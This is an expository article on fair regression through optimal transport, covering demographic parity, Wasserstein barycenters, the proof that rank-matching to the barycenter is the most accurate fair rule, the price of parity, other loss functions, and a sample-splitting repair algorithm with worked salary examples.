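# Fair regression by optimal transport: matching prediction distributions across groups with one-dimensional maps

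## Regression, group differences and the cost of moving a distribution

A regression model predicts a number, such as a salary, an exam grade, an insurance premium or a district's crime rate, from recorded features of a person or place. Fair regression studies models whose predictions are systematically higher for one group than for another, where a protected attribute such as sex or race defines the groups. Much of its recent theory uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least total cost. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* that, among predictions with the same distribution in every group, the most accurate ones solve a transport problem.

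Their example is a salary model. Each candidate has skills $x$, a group $s$ and a current market salary $Y$. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the expected salary given both skills and group,

$$f^*(x,s)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\,S=s].$$

The base predictor is a trained model that approximates $f^*$, and any later adjustment starts from it. If the market pays one group less for the same skills, an accurate base predictor gives that group lower predictions. A better algorithm only reproduces the market's gap more accurately.

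Deleting the group column seldom removes the gap either. Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025) note in *EquiPy* that a flexible model can rebuild the missing attribute from a mix of related variables, such as body height, which correlates strongly with sex. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, describes the legal counterpart, indirect discrimination, in which a variable highly correlated with the protected attribute serves as a proxy for it. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, built an income model from 207,019 survey records of Californian adults without using race as an input, and the predictions for White and non-White adults still had different distributions.

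### Equal averages, unequal distributions

Take two groups of five people each, with these predicted salaries in thousands. (The numbers are invented.)

| Within-group rank | Group A | Group B | Group B, everyone raised by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 34 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 40 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 46 | 58 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 52 | 64 |
| Average | 52 | 40 | 52 |

Adding a constant to every prediction in group B can equalize the two groups' averages, but it doesn't change the spread of group B's predictions. Group B's average is 12 lower, so adding 12 brings both averages to 52. Even after this shift, nobody in group B has a prediction above 70, while one person in five in group A does, so an employer who reserves a senior grade for predictions above 70 would still fill it entirely from group A. At the low end, group A has someone below 35 and the shifted group B has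 no one.

Demographic parity requires the whole distribution to match. The cumulative distribution function of a group, $F_s(t)$, gives the share of group $s$ whose prediction is at most $t$. A prediction rule $g$ satisfies demographic parity if, for every pair of groups $s$ and $s'$,

$$\sup_{t}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{P}(g(X,S)\le t\mid S=s)-\mathbb{P}(g(X,S)\le t\mid S=s')\,\bigr|=0.$$

Under demographic parity, the prediction is statistically independent of the group. The groups therefore have equal average predictions, equal medians and equal shares above any cut-off. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same condition for two groups in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) call it arguably the most studied fairness criterion, thanks to its simplicity, and acknowledge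 that it has known limitations. Whether it is a suitable aim for salaries is a separate question.

The left-hand side of the formula also measures how badly a model violates parity. It is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distribution functions, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. In the table, four-fifths of group B but only two-fifths of group A have predictions of 46 or less. This gap of 0.4 is the largest at any salary, so it is the KS distance. Raising group B's predictions by 12 reduces it to 0.2.

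Some published figures use a different convention. Fernandes Machado and colleagues define a KS measure that compares each group with the whole population instead of with another group. With two groups of equal size, this halves every value, so the KS value for the original table would be 0.2 instead of 0.4.

### Ranks and quantiles

The cumulative distribution function also turns a prediction into a within-group rank. Someone in group B with a prediction of 46 has rank $F_B(46)=0.8$, because four of the five people in that group have predictions no higher. The quantile function goes the other way, from a rank to a prediction:

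$$Q_s(u)=\inf\{t:F_s(t)\ge u\}.$$

So $Q_B(0.8)=46$ and $Q_A(0.8)=60$. The infimum covers ranks that nobody has. For example, no one in group A has rank 0.7, but 60 is the first salary at which the group's cumulative share reaches 0.7, so $Q_A(0.7)=60$ too. For a distribution without jumps or gaps, $F_s$ and $Q_s$ are ordinary inverses of each other.

Each row of the table compares the two quantile functions at one rank. The original groups differ by 4 at the lowest rank and by 28 at the highest, a variation that the average gap of 12 does not show. Parity holds exactly when the two quantile functions are the same.

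### What it costs to move a distribution

Parity by itself is easy to achieve. A model that predicts 46 for everybody has a KS distance of zero, but it is useless. We therefore also need to measure the accuracy lost by changing predictions. Squared error does this, because moving a prediction a distance $d$ away from the expected salary adds $d^2$ to its expected squared error. The task is then to make the distributions match with as little squared movement as possible.

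*An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (Galichon and Henry, 2026) traces optimal transport to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move piles of dirt into a given structure at minimum cost. Leonid Kantorovich rediscovered the problem in 1938, gave it a probabilistic form and used it to define a distance between distributions, now misattributed to Wasserstein.

Kantorovich's version works with couplings. A coupling of two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is a way of pairing them off. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of pairs $(x,y)$ in which $x$ on its own follows $\mu$ and $y$ on its own follows $\nu$. Any way of matching the five people in group B with the five in group A is a coupling, and the choice matters a good deal. Match lowest with lowest and continue upwards, and the average squared gap is

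$$\frac{4^2+6^2+8^2+14^2+28^2}{5}=219.2.$$

Match in the opposite order, lowest with highest, and it is 776.

A coupling may split people who share a value, sending half of them to one place and half to another. Monge's version of the problem instead requires a transport map, a function $T$ that sends each value to a single destination, chosen so that $T(x)$ follows $\nu$ whenever $x$ follows $\mu$. For example, the function that takes 28 to 32, 34 to 40, 40 to 48, 46 to 60 and 52 to 80 is a transport map from group B to group A. Sometimes no map exists. If a model predicts 50 for everyone in one group, and 40 for half of the other group and 60 for the rest, no function can map the first group's predictions to the second's, because it would have to send 50 to both 40 and 60. Wang and colleagues, like most authors in the field, therefore assume that no single value of the base prediction carries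 a positive share of a group. Real models do produce ties, so the assumption matters in practice.

The Wasserstein-2 distance takes the cheapest coupling. Its square is

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\bigl[(x-y)^2\bigr],$$

with $\gamma$ ranging over every coupling of $\mu$ and $\nu$. In general, finding the infimum means solving an optimisation problem. For distributions of single numbers there is a formula, which Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, states for Wasserstein distances of every finite order and which for order 2 reads

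$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\bigl(Q_\mu(u)-Q_\nu(u)\bigr)^2\,du.$$

The squared distance is the squared difference between the two quantile functions, averaged over all ranks, so the row-by-row matching in the table was already the best one. The squared distance is 219.2, and the distance is about 14.8, in thousands like the salaries. Raising group B by 12 reduces the squared distance by $12^2=144$, the part due to the difference in averages. The remaining 75.2 is due to a difference in shape, which adding a constant cannot change.

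The order-1 distance, $W_1$, averages the absolute gaps across ranks instead of the squared ones; in the table it is 12. Comparing it with $W_2$ shows roughly how uneven the gap is. On held-out data, Wang and colleagues measured a $W_1$ of 0.1865 and a $W_2$ of 0.1900 between their White and non-White income predictions, on a logarithmic scale where 0.19 corresponds to roughly 20 per cent of income. Because the two figures are so close, the gap must be nearly the same size at most ranks (its standard deviation is about 0.04). For those predictions, a constant shift in log income would remove most of the difference, and shape matters less than the invented table suggests. It is hard to guess how typical the Californian case is of other data.

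The KS distance can be large when the Wasserstein distances are small, and vice versa. Peyré shows this with distributions concentrated on one or two points, and the same can happen with salary predictions. Suppose a model predicts 40,000 for everyone in one group and 40,001 for everyone in the other. The KS distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein-2 distance is only 1 unit of currency. Now suppose the model predicts 40,000 for everyone in both groups, except for one person in a hundred in the second group, whose prediction is a million higher. The KS distance is now 0.01 and the Wasserstein-2 distance is 100,000. The KS distance is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall below any one cut-off, so it doesn't take into account how far apart the predictions are.

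What remains is to choose the distribution that both groups should move to. The barycenter is the one with the smallest group-weighted average of squared distances to the groups,

$$\nu^*=\arg\min_{\nu}\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu),$$

where $\mu_s$ is the distribution of base predictions in group $s$ and $p_s$ is that group's share of the population. Galichon and Henry introduce it by analogy with the weighted average of points, and in the simplest case it reduces to exactly that: if a group with three-quarters of the population sits entirely at 40 and the remaining quarter sits at 60, the barycenter sits at 45.

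In the table, each group is half the population. Predicting 46 for everyone gives an average squared movement of 212.8. Leaving group A alone and moving group B onto group A's distribution gives 109.6. Moving both groups onto the distribution with values 30, 37, 44, 53 and 66 gives 54.8, which is the lowest possible for any common distribution because this one is the barycenter. This move raises every prediction in group B and lowers every prediction in group A.

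### Where to intervene, and who can see the group label

Fairness methods can act at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by removing group differences from the features. In-processing changes the training, usually by adding a fairness penalty or constraint to the optimisation problem. Post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model and leaves the model as it is. It works on any black-box predictor without retraining, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) notes, so an organisation that already runs a finished model has good reason to prefer it. From here on, a repair means a post-processing step that brings the group distributions of a base predictor together, fully or in part.

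A repair also depends on whether the prediction rule can use the protected attribute. In the group-aware setting it can, and the final rule is a function $g(x,s)$ of features and group. In the group-unaware setting the rule is a function $g(x)$ of the features alone, although parity must still hold between the groups. Divol and Gaucher argue that the unaware setting matters in practice because the law may forbid direct use of the attribute, or the attribute may be missing at prediction time. Lawyers and computer scientists call such direct use disparate treatment, because two people with identical features can receive different predictions if they belong to different groups.

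The distinction concerns the final rule, regardless of the base predictor's inputs. The Californian income model did not use race as an input, but the repair that Wang and colleagues apply to it is group-aware because it needs each person's race to look up their rank within their own racial group.

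## The most accurate prediction rule that satisfies parity

If the final rule may use the group label, the least-error rule that satisfies parity has an explicit formula. With $F_s$, $Q_s$ and $p_s$ as before, Chzhen and colleagues proved that the best fair rule, where "fair" means satisfying demographic parity, is

$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\bigl(F_s(f^*(x,s))\bigr).$$

To apply the rule, we find the rank of a person's base prediction within their own group, look up the base prediction at that rank in every group, and average these predictions, weighting each group's prediction by its share of the population. Two people with the same within-group rank therefore get the same repaired prediction, even if they belong to different groups.

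Suppose group A makes up 25 per cent of the population and group B makes up 75 per cent, with these invented salaries in thousands. Each row stands for a fifth of each group.

| Within-group rank | Group A | Group B | Gap | Repaired value | Move in A | Move in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 28 | 8 | 26 | +6 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 36 | 12 | 33 | +9 | −3 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 38 | 8 | 36 | +6 | −2 |
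| 0.8 | 36 | 40 | 4 | 39 | +3 | −1 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 48 | 8 | 46 | +6 | −2 |
| Average | 30 | 38 | 8 | 36 | +6 | −2 |

Someone in group A with a base prediction of 24 has rank 0.4. The prediction at rank 0.4 in group B is 36, so the repaired prediction is $0.25\times24+0.75\times36=33$. Someone in group B with a base prediction of 36 also gets a repaired prediction of 33.

### Why no fair rule has a smaller error

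The proof starts from the mean squared error of an arbitrary rule $g$, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-g)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(f^*-g)^2].$$

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, $2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)(f^*-g)]$, which is zero because, given a person's features and group, $f^*-g$ is fixed and $Y-f^*$ averages to zero. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, obtain the identity from Pythagoras' theorem. No rule can reduce $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)^2]$, the noise in the outcome, so the task is to stay as close to $f^*$ as parity allows, and the outcomes $Y$ no longer appear in the problem.

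Now take any fair rule $g$. It may use the features in whatever way it likes, and it need not be a function of the base prediction. Because of parity, its predictions have one common distribution $\nu$ in every group. Each person in group $s$ has a base prediction and a fair prediction, and these pairs form a coupling of $\mu_s$ and $\nu$. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the cost of the cheapest coupling, so this particular coupling can't cost less:

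$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^*-g)^2\mid S=s\bigr]\;\ge\;W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu).$$

Averaging over the groups gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(f^*-g)^2]\;\ge\;\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)\;\ge\;\min_{\nu'}\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu').$$

The barycenter $\nu^*$ attains the minimum on the right. Every fair rule must therefore move the predictions by at least that much on average.

To achieve this bound, let $Q^*$ be the quantile function of the barycenter, and send each base prediction $z$ in group $s$ to $Q^*(F_s(z))$. If there are no ties, the ranks $F_s(z)$ are uniform between 0 and 1 in every group, so applying $Q^*$ to them gives every group the distribution $\nu^*$, and the rule satisfies parity. The rule also preserves the order of predictions within each group, and on a line the order-preserving coupling minimizes the mean squared distance. The mean squared change in group $s$'s predictions is therefore exactly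 $W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu^*)$, so the rule meets the bound.

Finally, we find the barycenter. By the quantile formula for the Wasserstein distance,

$$\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)=\int_0^1\sum_s p_s\bigl(Q_s(u)-Q_\nu(u)\bigr)^2\,du.$$

At each rank $u$, the value of $Q_\nu(u)$ that minimizes the weighted squared distance to the groups' predictions is their weighted mean, $\sum_s p_sQ_s(u)$. The resulting function is nondecreasing, as a quantile function must be, because it is a weighted mean of nondecreasing functions. Substituting $Q^*=\sum_s p_sQ_s$ into the rule gives the formula of the theorem.

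The optimal rule matches people by rank because this makes the distributions equal with the smallest loss of accuracy. The proof doesn't assume that two people at rank 0.4 in their respective groups are equally skilled. Chzhen and colleagues also offer a moral reading, in which candidates with the same rank in their groups should receive the same salary. One can reject that reading, for example because one group has more experience on average, and still accept the theorem.

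### What the theorem assumes

The formula applies only in the group-aware setting, because it uses the label $s$ to select $F_s$. Without the label, the best fair rule is different and harder to find.

The formula also needs predictions without ties. Chzhen and colleagues assume that the base predictions have a density in each group. In *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) assume only that no single predicted value accounts for a positive share of a group and that the variances are finite.

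Ties matter in the earlier example, where the model predicts 50 for everyone in one group, and 40 for half of the other group and 60 for the rest. If the groups are equally large, half of the barycenter's predictions are 45 and half are 55, so half of the first group must move from 50 to 45 and the other half from 50 to 55. Le Gouic and colleagues let the rule randomise in such cases, so a coin toss decides who gets which prediction. The average squared movement is then 25. If the rule can't randomise and everyone in the first group has the same features, they must all get the same prediction. Parity then requires the same prediction for everyone in the other group too, and the smallest possible average squared movement doubles to 50.

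The five-row table also has ties, since a fifth of each group shares each value. These ties cause no problem because the blocks are equal in size and each block moves as a whole.

The third assumption is squared loss, measured from the true expected outcome $f^*$. A trained model only approximates $f^*$, so applying the formula to the model's predictions gives the fair rule closest to the model, which is not quite the one closest to $f^*$. Le Gouic and colleagues call this a projection to fairness and apply it to any estimator.

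Error is also measured against market salaries, which include the effects of any discrimination. If the market underpays group A, correcting this counts as error. The theorem identifies the fair rule whose predictions are closest to market salaries. This suits an employer that must predict those salaries, but perhaps not one that thinks the market is wrong.

### The price of parity

The price of parity is the increase in mean squared error that the best fair rule suffers relative to $f^*$. By the theorem, it equals the weighted sum of squared distances to the barycenter. For two groups it simplifies to

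$$\text{price}=p_A\,p_B\,W_2^2(\mu_A,\mu_B).$$

This follows from the moves at a single rank. If the gap between the groups at that rank is $\Delta$, people in group A move by $p_B\Delta$ and people in group B move by $p_A\Delta$ in the opposite direction. The weighted squared movement is

$$p_A(p_B\Delta)^2+p_B(p_A\Delta)^2=p_Ap_B\Delta^2,$$

because the shares add up to 1. Averaging $\Delta^2$ over the ranks gives the squared distance.

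In the worked example, the squared gaps are 64, 144, 64, 16 and 64, with an average of 70.4. Parity therefore raises the mean squared error by $0.25\times0.75\times70.4=13.2$. We can check this by averaging the squared moves. In group A they are 36, 81, 36, 9 and 36, an average of 39.6. In group B they are 4, 9, 4, 1 and 4, an average of 4.4. Weighted by the population shares, these averages add up to $9.9+3.3=13.2$. If actual salaries varied around $f^*$ with a variance of 50, the mean squared error would rise from 50 to 63.2.

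Other ways of reaching parity require more squared movement of the predictions. Predicting 36 for everyone requires 56.8, and moving group A onto group B's distribution while leaving B alone requires $0.25\times70.4=17.6$. An identity that Wang and colleagues use explains the difference. If the groups' quantile functions are replaced by any new pair, the total squared movement equals the squared change in their weighted average plus $p_Ap_B$ times the squared change in their gap, with both squares averaged over ranks. Parity only requires the gap to vanish, which accounts for the 13.2. Moving group A onto group B also raises the weighted average, which adds 4.4 and is unnecessary for parity.

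In this example, shifting every prediction up by 6 in group A and down by 2 in group B equalizes only the averages and adds 12 to the mean squared error. The shifted distributions are still a squared distance of 6.4 apart, and removing that difference adds the remaining 1.2. In some models, a constant shift is enough to achieve parity. Chzhen and Schreuder study a linear model in which each group has its own constant, $f^*(x,s)=\langle x,\beta\rangle+b_s$. If the features have the same distribution in every group, the most accurate fair rule replaces each $b_s$ with the weighted average of the constants, which increases the mean squared error by their weighted variance.

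With more than two groups, requiring parity raises the lowest achievable mean squared error by the sum of $p_sp_{s'}W_2^2(\mu_s,\mu_{s'})$ over all pairs of groups. This is the usual formula for a variance in terms of pairwise differences, applied at each rank. Chzhen and Schreuder use the same quantity, the weighted sum of squared distances to the barycenter, to measure how unfair a predictor is. If the weights are the population shares, the unfairness of $f^*$ equals the increase in error from removing it. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) includes a factor of one half in the squared distance, which would change the value in the example from 70.4 to 35.2 but leave the barycenter and the repaired predictions the same.

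For given distributions, parity increases the mean squared error most when the two groups are equally large, and the increase falls towards zero as one of them shrinks. If group A had 1 per cent of the population instead of 25, the same gaps would increase the error by only 0.7. But the prediction for each member of group A would then move by 99 per cent of the gap, so a small increase in mean squared error doesn't mean that the repair leaves everyone's prediction nearly unchanged.

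### Who moves, and what stays the same

The smaller group's predictions move further. In the example, group A's predictions rise by 6 on average and group B's fall by 2, in inverse proportion to the groups' shares of the population. Because the changes are squared, group A accounts for 9.9 of the 13.2 increase in mean squared error, or three-quarters, although it has only a quarter of the people. With two groups, each group's share of the increase always equals the other group's share of the population.

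The repair preserves the order of predictions within each group, because a higher base prediction means a higher rank and a higher rank means a higher repaired prediction. The order can change between groups. For example, someone in group B with a base prediction of 38 starts above someone in group A with 36, but the person in group B ends at 36 and the person in group A at 39. Someone in group B who starts at the same 36 ends at only 33. A group-aware rule involves this kind of disparate treatment, and in a salary model the difference could easily amount to several thousand a year.

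The population mean doesn't change either. It is 36 before the repair and 36 afterwards, since the repair keeps the weighted average of the two groups' predictions at every rank. That may seem to conflict with a formula that Chzhen and colleagues give for the extra salary an employer pays under the fair rule. They take a candidate $x$ in group 1 and a candidate $\bar x$ in group 2 who have the same within-group rank. The fair rule pays both of them the same, and the pair costs more than at market salaries by

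$$\Delta=(p_2-p_1)\bigl(f^*(\bar x,2)-f^*(x,1)\bigr).$$

(The last term of the published formula misprints $x$ as $\bar x$.) If group 2 is larger and has the higher salary at that rank, $\Delta$ is positive.

At rank 0.4 in the example, the pair earns $24+36=60$ in the market and $33+33=66$ under the fair rule. The difference of 6 is $(0.75-0.25)\times12$, which matches the formula. The pair's total pay is higher under the fair rule at every rank in the table, by 4 on average.

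The two results agree because a matched pair has one person from each group, while the population has three members of group B for every member of group A. At rank 0.4, the market pays one member of A and three of B a total of $24+3\times36=132$. The fair rule pays the four of them 33 each, which is also 132. The effect on an employer's wage bill therefore depends on whom it hires. If it hires equal numbers from the two groups, across all ranks, the average salary rises from 34 to 36. If it hires in proportion to the population, the average stays at 36, and if it hires only from group B, the average falls from 38 to 36.

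### From classifiers to regression

The barycenter was first used in this field for classification. A classifier typically computes a score between 0 and 1 and accepts people who score above a threshold. Equal acceptance rates at one threshold don't guarantee equal rates at another, so Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, required the whole distribution of scores to match across groups. They then looked for the adjustment to the scores that changes the fewest decisions. Moving a score from $z$ to $T(z)$ changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the two values, which has probability $|z-T(z)|$ when the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected share of changed decisions is therefore the average absolute movement, and the best common distribution minimises the weighted sum of Wasserstein-1 distances to the groups' original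 score distributions.

Minimizing absolute distances gives a different repair from minimizing squared error. The best value at each rank is now a weighted median, which for two groups of unequal size is the larger group's value. If we read the salaries in the example as scores of 0.20, 0.24 and so on, the best repair for a classifier leaves the scores of group B, the majority, unchanged and moves group A onto B's distribution. Averaged over thresholds, this changes 2 per cent of decisions, compared with 3 per cent for the squared-error repair.

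*A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to regression. It replaced absolute movement with squared movement and named the share-weighted Wasserstein-2 barycenter as the common distribution that changes the model's outputs least. Le Gouic and colleagues then posted a proof that this barycenter gives the most accurate fair regression rule, and Chzhen and colleagues posted theirs shortly afterwards. Each team describes the other's result as independent.

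Some NeurIPS referees doubted that the theorem in Chzhen and colleagues' paper was new enough. One found it "not very surprising" after the earlier work on classifiers. Another asked whether it was more than a modification of the method of Jiang and colleagues, and raised the paper's score after the authors replied. The referees were partly right, because Chiappa and colleagues had already identified the barycenter as the target. But Chiappa and colleagues compared only ways of transporting a given model's outputs. The 2020 proofs cover every fair rule, including rules that ignore the base prediction and work directly from the features, and they show that the fair rule that moves predictions least also increases prediction error least.

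The two versions of the theorem differ in scope. The lower bound of Le Gouic and colleagues applies to any set of rules, not only those that satisfy parity. Given densities, it is exact when membership of the set depends only on the distribution of predictions in each group, as it does for the set of rules whose group averages have a variance below some limit. Chzhen and colleagues note that Le Gouic and colleagues' result also covers predictions with several components. They add a finite-sample guarantee for a rule estimated from data.

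### Replacing squared loss

Squared loss suits a model that predicts averages. It suits a model of medians, counts or probabilities less well. Feng and colleagues keep the structure of the proof and replace the squared distance with whatever loss the model uses. Their central quantity is the induced cost,

$$C(z,q)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(q,Y)\mid f^*(X,S)=z\bigr],$$

the expected loss from predicting $q$ for someone whose score under $f^*$ is $z$. This requires the score to carry everything that the features and group reveal about the outcome. Two people with the same score must have the same distribution of outcomes, including the same spread. Squared loss needs only the correct mean, as Wang and colleagues point out, because the remaining noise adds the same amount to the error of every rule.

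The best fair rule then solves a barycenter problem with $C$ in place of the squared distance. Whether it still matches people by rank depends on the cost. Feng and colleagues' condition is

$$\frac{\partial^2C(z,q)}{\partial z\,\partial q}<0,$$

which Wang and colleagues call the Spence-Mirrlees condition. Take two scores $z<z'$ and two predictions $q<q'$. Integrating the mixed derivative over the rectangle between them gives

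$$\bigl[C(z,q)+C(z',q')\bigr]-\bigl[C(z,q')+C(z',q)\bigr]<0.$$

Under squared loss, the total loss is always lower when the person with the lower score gets the lower prediction. An optimal transport plan therefore contains no crossed pairs, and the map is nondecreasing. In the example, sending 24 to 33 and 36 to 39 gives a total loss of $81+9=90$, and swapping the destinations gives $225+9=234$. The mixed derivative of squared loss is −2 everywhere, so the difference of 144 is 2 times the area of the rectangle whose sides are the gap between the scores and the gap between the predictions, $12\times6$.

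The condition holds for any strictly convex function of the prediction error when the noise is independent of the features and group. It also holds for the cross-entropy loss of probability models and for the likelihoods of generalised regression models, such as Poisson regression for counts. It fails for costs that grow more slowly as the distance moved increases. Suppose the cost is the square root of the distance moved, and people at 30 and 38 must end at 38 and 46. Moving each up by 8 has a total cost of $2\sqrt8\approx5.7$. Leaving the person at 38 in place and moving the other from 30 to 46 has a total cost of 4, so the optimal map reverses their order.

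When the condition holds, the best fair rule again applies one common quantile function to each person's within-group rank. That function's value at rank $u$ is the $q$ that minimises $\sum_sp_s\,C(Q_s(u),q)$.

| Loss | Common value at each rank |
|---|---|
| Squared | Weighted mean of the groups' predictions |
| Cross-entropy | Weighted mean of the groups' predicted probabilities |
| Poisson likelihood, for a model that predicts the logarithm of a rate | Logarithm of the weighted mean of the groups' rates |
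| Absolute | Median of the weighted mixture of the groups' outcome distributions |

The loss matters even when there is an exact formula, as in the Poisson case. If groups with shares of 0.25 and 0.75 have rates of 2 and 6 at some rank, the best common rate is the weighted mean, 5. Applying the squared-loss formula directly to the model's output would average the log rates and give a rate of about 4.6.

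Under absolute loss, the best common value generally has no closed formula, because it is the median of a mixture and depends on how noisy the outcomes are. At rank 0.6 in the worked example, the groups' predictions are 30 and 38. With normally distributed noise, the best common value is about 37.1 if the standard deviation is 2 and about 36.1 if it is 10. As the noise disappears, the value approaches 38, group B's own prediction, just as in the repair for classifiers. Computing the value this way requires knowing the noise distribution. Feng and colleagues avoid this by fitting the common quantile function directly to observed outcomes, so their method needs outcome data, while the squared-loss repair does not.

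Feng and colleagues tested their method on quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of its mean, using violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. They compared it with a method by Liu and colleagues (2022) that finds the fair rule closest in squared distance to an ordinary quantile regression. Over 100 random splits of the data, Feng and colleagues' method had a lower quantile loss and also kept the KS distance low. They attribute the improvement to minimising the right loss and to estimating one common quantile function instead of a separate one for each of four racial categories, some of them small. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the choice of loss.

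The single-score requirement also excludes some ordinary situations. If jobs paid on commission have the same expected salary as other jobs but a wider spread, a person's outcome distribution depends on both a mean and a variance. Ranking people on one scale is then not enough, and Feng and colleagues leave the best fair rule for that case as an open problem.

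## Running the repair on data

The formula for the best fair rule contains three unknown quantities: the expected outcome $f^*$, the distribution of base predictions in each group, and the groups' shares of the population. Chzhen and colleagues estimate all three from data and put the estimates into the formula. Estimating $f^*$ requires recorded outcomes, but the other two estimates need only features and group labels, which are often easier to get. For example, an employer may know the salaries of 5,000 employees but hold the CVs of 50,000 applicants.

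The procedure has eight steps.

1. Train the base predictor on people whose outcomes are known.
2. Collect a repair sample from each group, with features but no outcomes. Leave out anyone in the training data.
3. Split each group's repair sample at random into a rank half and a quantile half.
4. Run the base predictor on everyone in both halves and add a tiny random number to each prediction.
5. Sort each half.
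6. For a new person, add a tiny random number to the base prediction. Then find the share of their own group's rank half that scores no higher. This share is their rank.
7. Read off the score at that rank in every group's quantile half.
8. Average these scores, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

In the pseudocode below, lists start at position 1 and `noise` is a fresh uniform draw between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.

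```
PREPARE (once)
for each group s:
    split the repair sample of s at random into R[s] and Q[s]
    replace each person in R[s] and Q[s] by model(person, s) + noise
    sort R[s] and Q[s]

PREDICT (person x in group s)
z = model(x, s) + noise
k = number of values in R[s] that are <= z
total = 0
for each group t:
    i = max(1, ceil(k * size(Q[t]) / size(R[s])))
    total = total + share[t] * Q[t][i]
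return total
```

The `max` handles a score lower than all those in the rank half. Chzhen and colleagues' pseudocode uses the new score's insertion position in the list, rather than a count. For a score higher than all those in the rank half, that position is one past the end of the list.

### One new person

Suppose the repair sample contains 8 people from group A and 24 from group B, so the shares are 0.25 and 0.75. A new applicant from group A has a base prediction of 33, in thousands. The repair needs three of the four sorted lists (the numbers are again invented):

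| List | Scores |
|---|---|
| Group A, rank half | 21, 25, 31, 38 |
| Group A, quantile half | 20, 26, 30, 39 |
| Group B, quantile half | 27, 29, 31, 34, 36, 37, 38, 39, 41, 43, 46, 50 |

Three of the four scores in group A's rank half are at most 33, so the applicant's rank is 0.75. The score at that rank is 30 in group A's quantile half (the third of four) and 41 in group B's (the ninth of twelve). The repaired prediction is $0.25\times30+0.75\times41=38.25$.

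The exact formula would include the applicant's own prediction of 33 in this average, because looking up a person's rank in their own group returns their own prediction. Here the two halves of the data contain different people, so the look-up returns 30 instead. Replacing the 30 with 33 would give a prediction of 39, but the result would then depend on more than the applicant's rank, and the proof of the fairness guarantee would no longer apply.

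A sample this small also makes the repair coarse. Everyone in group A with a base prediction from 31 up to just under 38 receives 38.25, and at 38 the repaired prediction jumps to 47.25. With 1,000 people in each half, each step covers only a tenth of a percentage point of rank. Wang and colleagues also interpolate between points of the adjusted quantile functions, which smooths the jumps.

### Why the samples are separate

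The repair sample must exclude the training data because a flexible model fits the people it was trained on too closely. A fully grown regression tree can return each training person's actual salary, including the part due to luck. Its predictions for those people are then more spread out than those for new applicants. If we ranked new applicants against the training predictions, too many would land in the middle. The proofs require a new person's score to behave like one more draw from the repair sample, so the sample must also come from the population on which the model will be used.

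Splitting the repair sample in two makes a new person's rank independent of the scores that the rank is used to look up. Chzhen and colleagues need this independence for their accuracy bound and for one of their two fairness results. Their main fairness bound does not need it, because its proof treats the look-up lists as fixed. If a group is very small, one could therefore use the whole sample for both ranking and look-up and still keep that bound. Wang and colleagues estimate each group's distribution from a single calibration sample, which their theory requires to be independent of the training data.

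If the repair sample deliberately contains extra people from a small group, its group shares won't match the population's. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) estimates the shares from the repair sample, which works if the sample reflects the population. Chzhen and colleagues estimate them from a separate list of group labels, so the repair sample can have any mix. Wrong shares don't harm parity, since every group still uses the same weighted average, but they reduce accuracy. In the earlier example with shares of 0.25 and 0.75, using 0.5 for both groups would raise the error added by enforcing parity from 13.2 to 17.6.

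### Why tree models need noise

Chzhen and colleagues suggest noise of about $\sigma=10^{-5}$, and Le Nhat and colleagues use $10^{-6}$. The noise is added to break ties, and at this size it has almost no effect on a prediction.

Ties are common in models built from decision trees. A regression tree sorts people into leaves by testing their features, and it predicts one value per leaf, so a tree with 20 leaves can make at most 20 different predictions. A random forest averages many trees and makes many more different predictions, but two people who share a leaf in every tree still get the same one.

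Suppose half of group A scores below 40, 30 per cent scores exactly 40, and the rest score higher. Without noise, everyone at 40 has rank 0.8, so the repair gives them all the same value. If group B has no ties, its repaired predictions between ranks 0.5 and 0.8 are spread out, and the KS distance between the groups is 0.3. A larger repair sample would not reduce it. Noise puts the people at 40 in random order, so they fill the ranks from 0.5 to 0.8 evenly and their repaired predictions spread out as group B's do.

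As with Le Gouic and colleagues' coin toss, two applicants with the same prediction of 40 may now receive repaired salaries several thousand apart by chance. The same applicant may also get a different answer on a second request unless the operator draws each person's noise once and stores it.

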